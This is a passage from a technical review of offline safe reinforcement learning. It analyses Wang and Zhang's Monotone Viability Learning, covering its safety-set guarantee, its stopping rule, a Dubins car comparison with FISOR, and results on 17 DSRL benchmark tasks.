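A calibration step then divides the odds by 199 and multiplies them by a constant fitted to a separate set of recorded runs. The result estimates the share of recorded actions that succeed. The state stays in the set if this estimate is at least p_min (0.1 by default). The weighting therefore gives successful actions more influence on the network's training without changing the 10% cutoff.

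**Protecting recorded safe segments.** Wang and Zhang keep a recorded state in layer k, whatever the network predicts, if its run continues for at least k steps without a violation. They do this because later layers can't restore a wrongly removed state, and the error can spread to the states that lead to it. A state kept by mistake can still drop out later.

If the controller waited in A only 5% of the time, the 10% cutoff would remove A at the third layer and leave the set empty. A recorded run that waits once and then moves through B to C makes three safe steps, which is enough to protect A at that layer. But the runs needed to protect A become rarer as k grows. At the tenth layer, a run would have to wait eight times in a row, which happens in about four of every 100 billion visits.

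**The guarantee.** The theorem for the learned sets assumes deterministic dynamics and a set M of safe states. From every state in M, at least a share α of the behaviour policy's actions must keep the system in M without a violation. The estimated shares may be too high by at most ε₊ and too low by at most ε₋. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

then every learned set contains M and lies inside the true Kₖ. The proof goes layer by layer. A state in M has a true share of at least α, so its estimate is at least p_min and it stays. A state outside Kₖ has no action that leads into the previous set, so its true share is zero. Its estimate is then at most ε₊, which is below p_min, and it drops out. With p_min = 0.1 and errors of up to 0.04 in either direction, α must be at least 0.14.

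The condition on α can exclude part of the feasible region. In the earlier system s' = 2s + a, the feasible region runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the recorded actions are spread evenly over the same range. At s = 0.8, only the actions from −1 to −0.8 lead to a next state of 0.8 or below, and these make up exactly 10% of the recorded actions. Even with perfect estimates, the learned sets therefore shrink to the interval from −0.8 to 0.8, apart from protected states. If a quarter of the recorded actions were −1 and another quarter were +1, the method would recover the whole region.

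The error limits must hold at every state in the previous set, including states missing from the log. Recorded data cannot confirm this, so the theorem does not remove the extrapolation problem.

**When to stop.** A set computed with k layers includes states that are certain to lead to a violation, but only after more than k steps. In the benchmark tests, training runs for 20 to 100 layers. It stops when, in five consecutive checks, the share of held-out states in the set has changed by at most 0.5 percentage points across eight consecutive layers. A slow system can pass this test too early. Suppose the boat from the earlier example drifts toward the weir by only 0.001 per step, and the held-out positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5. Seven further layers remove only 0.47% of the positions, so training would stop at layer 20 and rate almost 99% of the positions as safe, although none of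 them is safe.

The final policy imitates the most rewarding 20% of the recorded runs whose total cost is at most 10. Two more networks predict whether an action leads safely into the second-to-last set. If both outputs are at least 0.99, the controller takes the policy's action. Otherwise, it compares that action with nine slightly altered ones and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This fallback action does not have to pass the safety check, and its predicted cost assumes that the behaviour policy takes over afterwards. The theorem therefore does not cover the actions the controller takes.

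### The Dubins car comparison

Wang and Zhang compared the learned sets with a reference set from an independent numerical solution for a Dubins car that must avoid a round obstacle. Their method and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 recorded transitions, while the July update used the true dynamics. "Overlap" is the number of states in both the learned set and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them. The figures are averages over three seeds.

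| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| July update with known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The log-based method matched the one given the dynamics and took about 1/65 of the time. Their overlap differed by about as much as it varies between seeds. The July update accepted half as many unsafe states, which matters more for safety than overlap.

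The test does not show how well the methods work over long horizons. The car travels one unit per second, its tightest turn has a radius of 1, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.8. A car heading straight for the obstacle's centre can avoid it from about 1.5 units away. From any closer, even the tightest turn ends in a collision within about a second, or ten control steps. The accuracy of Monotone Viability Learning levelled off at about ten layers, as expected from this geometry.

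In all of its errors, FISOR treated safe states as unsafe. Wang and Zhang point out that its zero level does not exactly mark the feasible region, but discounting alone does not explain these errors because it shifts that level in the opposite direction, making unsafe states look safe. Discounting also has little effect over ten steps, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90.

FISOR's expectile regression is a more likely cause, because it overestimates the lowest danger in a state and the excess carries over to earlier states. Zheng and colleagues had seen this in their own navigation example, where a smaller τ gave a smaller, more conservative feasible region. They considered this acceptable because it favours safe policies.

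The recorded actions may have made the effect stronger. The log contains steering angles drawn uniformly from the whole range and others at the limits. Near the boundary of the feasible region, only very hard steering avoids the obstacle, so many recorded actions there end in a collision. Monotone Viability Learning keeps a state if 10% of the actions succeed, whereas FISOR's average can reject it.

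The size of the penalty may also have contributed. In the earlier example, FISOR's usual settings required 73% of a state's recorded actions to be safe. With τ = 0.995, the value Wang and Zhang chose for their method, the figure falls to 11%. They ran FISOR with its original settings, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the sets and τ. Running FISOR with τ = 0.995 would separate them.

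### Results on 17 benchmark tasks

Wang and Zhang also tested their method on 17 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with a cost limit of 10, three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. The baselines included FISOR, the constrained decision transformer, and two recent methods, LSPC and GSCO, which impose constraints in the latent space of a generative model. The table gives average reward, then average cost as a fraction of the limit.

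| Method | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.73, 1.41 | 0.44, 1.18 |
| FISOR | 0.43, 0.17 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| LSPC | 0.50, 0.88 | 0.71, 1.09 |
| GSCO | 0.52, 0.07 | 0.42, 0.15 |
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.56, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.03 |

Monotone Viability Learning and GSCO were the only methods to stay within the limit on all 17 tasks. On seven tasks, Monotone Viability Learning had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit, and on two others it tied for the highest.

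FISOR did worse in the new comparison than in its original tests. Zheng and colleagues used a cost limit of 5 for these tasks, so their scores correspond to average total costs of 0.5 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.25 on MetaDrive. The new scores correspond to 1.7 and 3.8. Monotone Viability Learning's totals were 0.4 and 0.3, so its advantage over the original FISOR results on Bullet-Safety-Gym is mostly in reward.

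The ablations used the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with results shown only in plots. The imitation policy without any safety check earned the highest reward, at a cost close to the limit. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost at every step reduced cost somewhat and reward substantially. The full method had the lowest cost of the three. The safety check therefore lowers cost, but the reward comes largely from imitating good recorded runs.

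Removing calibration raised the cost and left the reward about the same. Removing the protection of recorded segments raised the cost further and lowered the reward, even though it makes the sets smaller and the check stricter. This is probably because more actions then fail the check and the controller relies more on the fallback, which is less safe alone than the full method. On DroneCircle, where a drone must circle inside a boundary, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced the cost, but raising it to 0.3 increased it again, possibly for the same reason.

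Training the safety networks on a quarter of the data hardly changed reward or cost on three tasks. But the imitation policy and the cost estimates still came from the full dataset, so the test shows only that the safety check needs less data.

### Applying the corrections to data density

All five works test their updates on physical constraints such as collisions, falls and speed limits. None tests a constraint on data density, although the formulas would allow one, with drawbacks that differ by formula.

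The July update is exact only for a density of 1 when E replaces h, as in the discounted LDM. Using E(s,a) + ln c instead, which is positive where the density is below c, would move the exact level to the chosen threshold. In the earlier example, the discounted model permitted an action even though an energy of 20, above the limit of 5, was unavoidable 138 steps later. With the shifted penalty, the value there is 15 × 0.99¹³⁸, or about 3.7, which is positive, so the controller would reject the action. But each threshold would need its own function, and all permitted actions would have the value 0, so the controller could not rank them by safety.

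The method of Lee and colleagues would avoid both problems, because adding a constant to the penalty adds the same constant to the value. One function would then work for every threshold, as in the undiscounted LDM. The method would still need known dynamics, which an offline learner does not have, and would cover only a finite period.

Monotone Viability Learning already learns from logged data, but it assumes that the cost depends only on the state the system reaches. An LDM's density also depends on the action. Treating each state-action pair as a single state would solve this. A transition would then get the label 1 if the next recorded pair belongs to the previous set. The threshold would have to exclude some of the recorded pairs. Otherwise, every label would be 1 and the network could classify any action as familiar.
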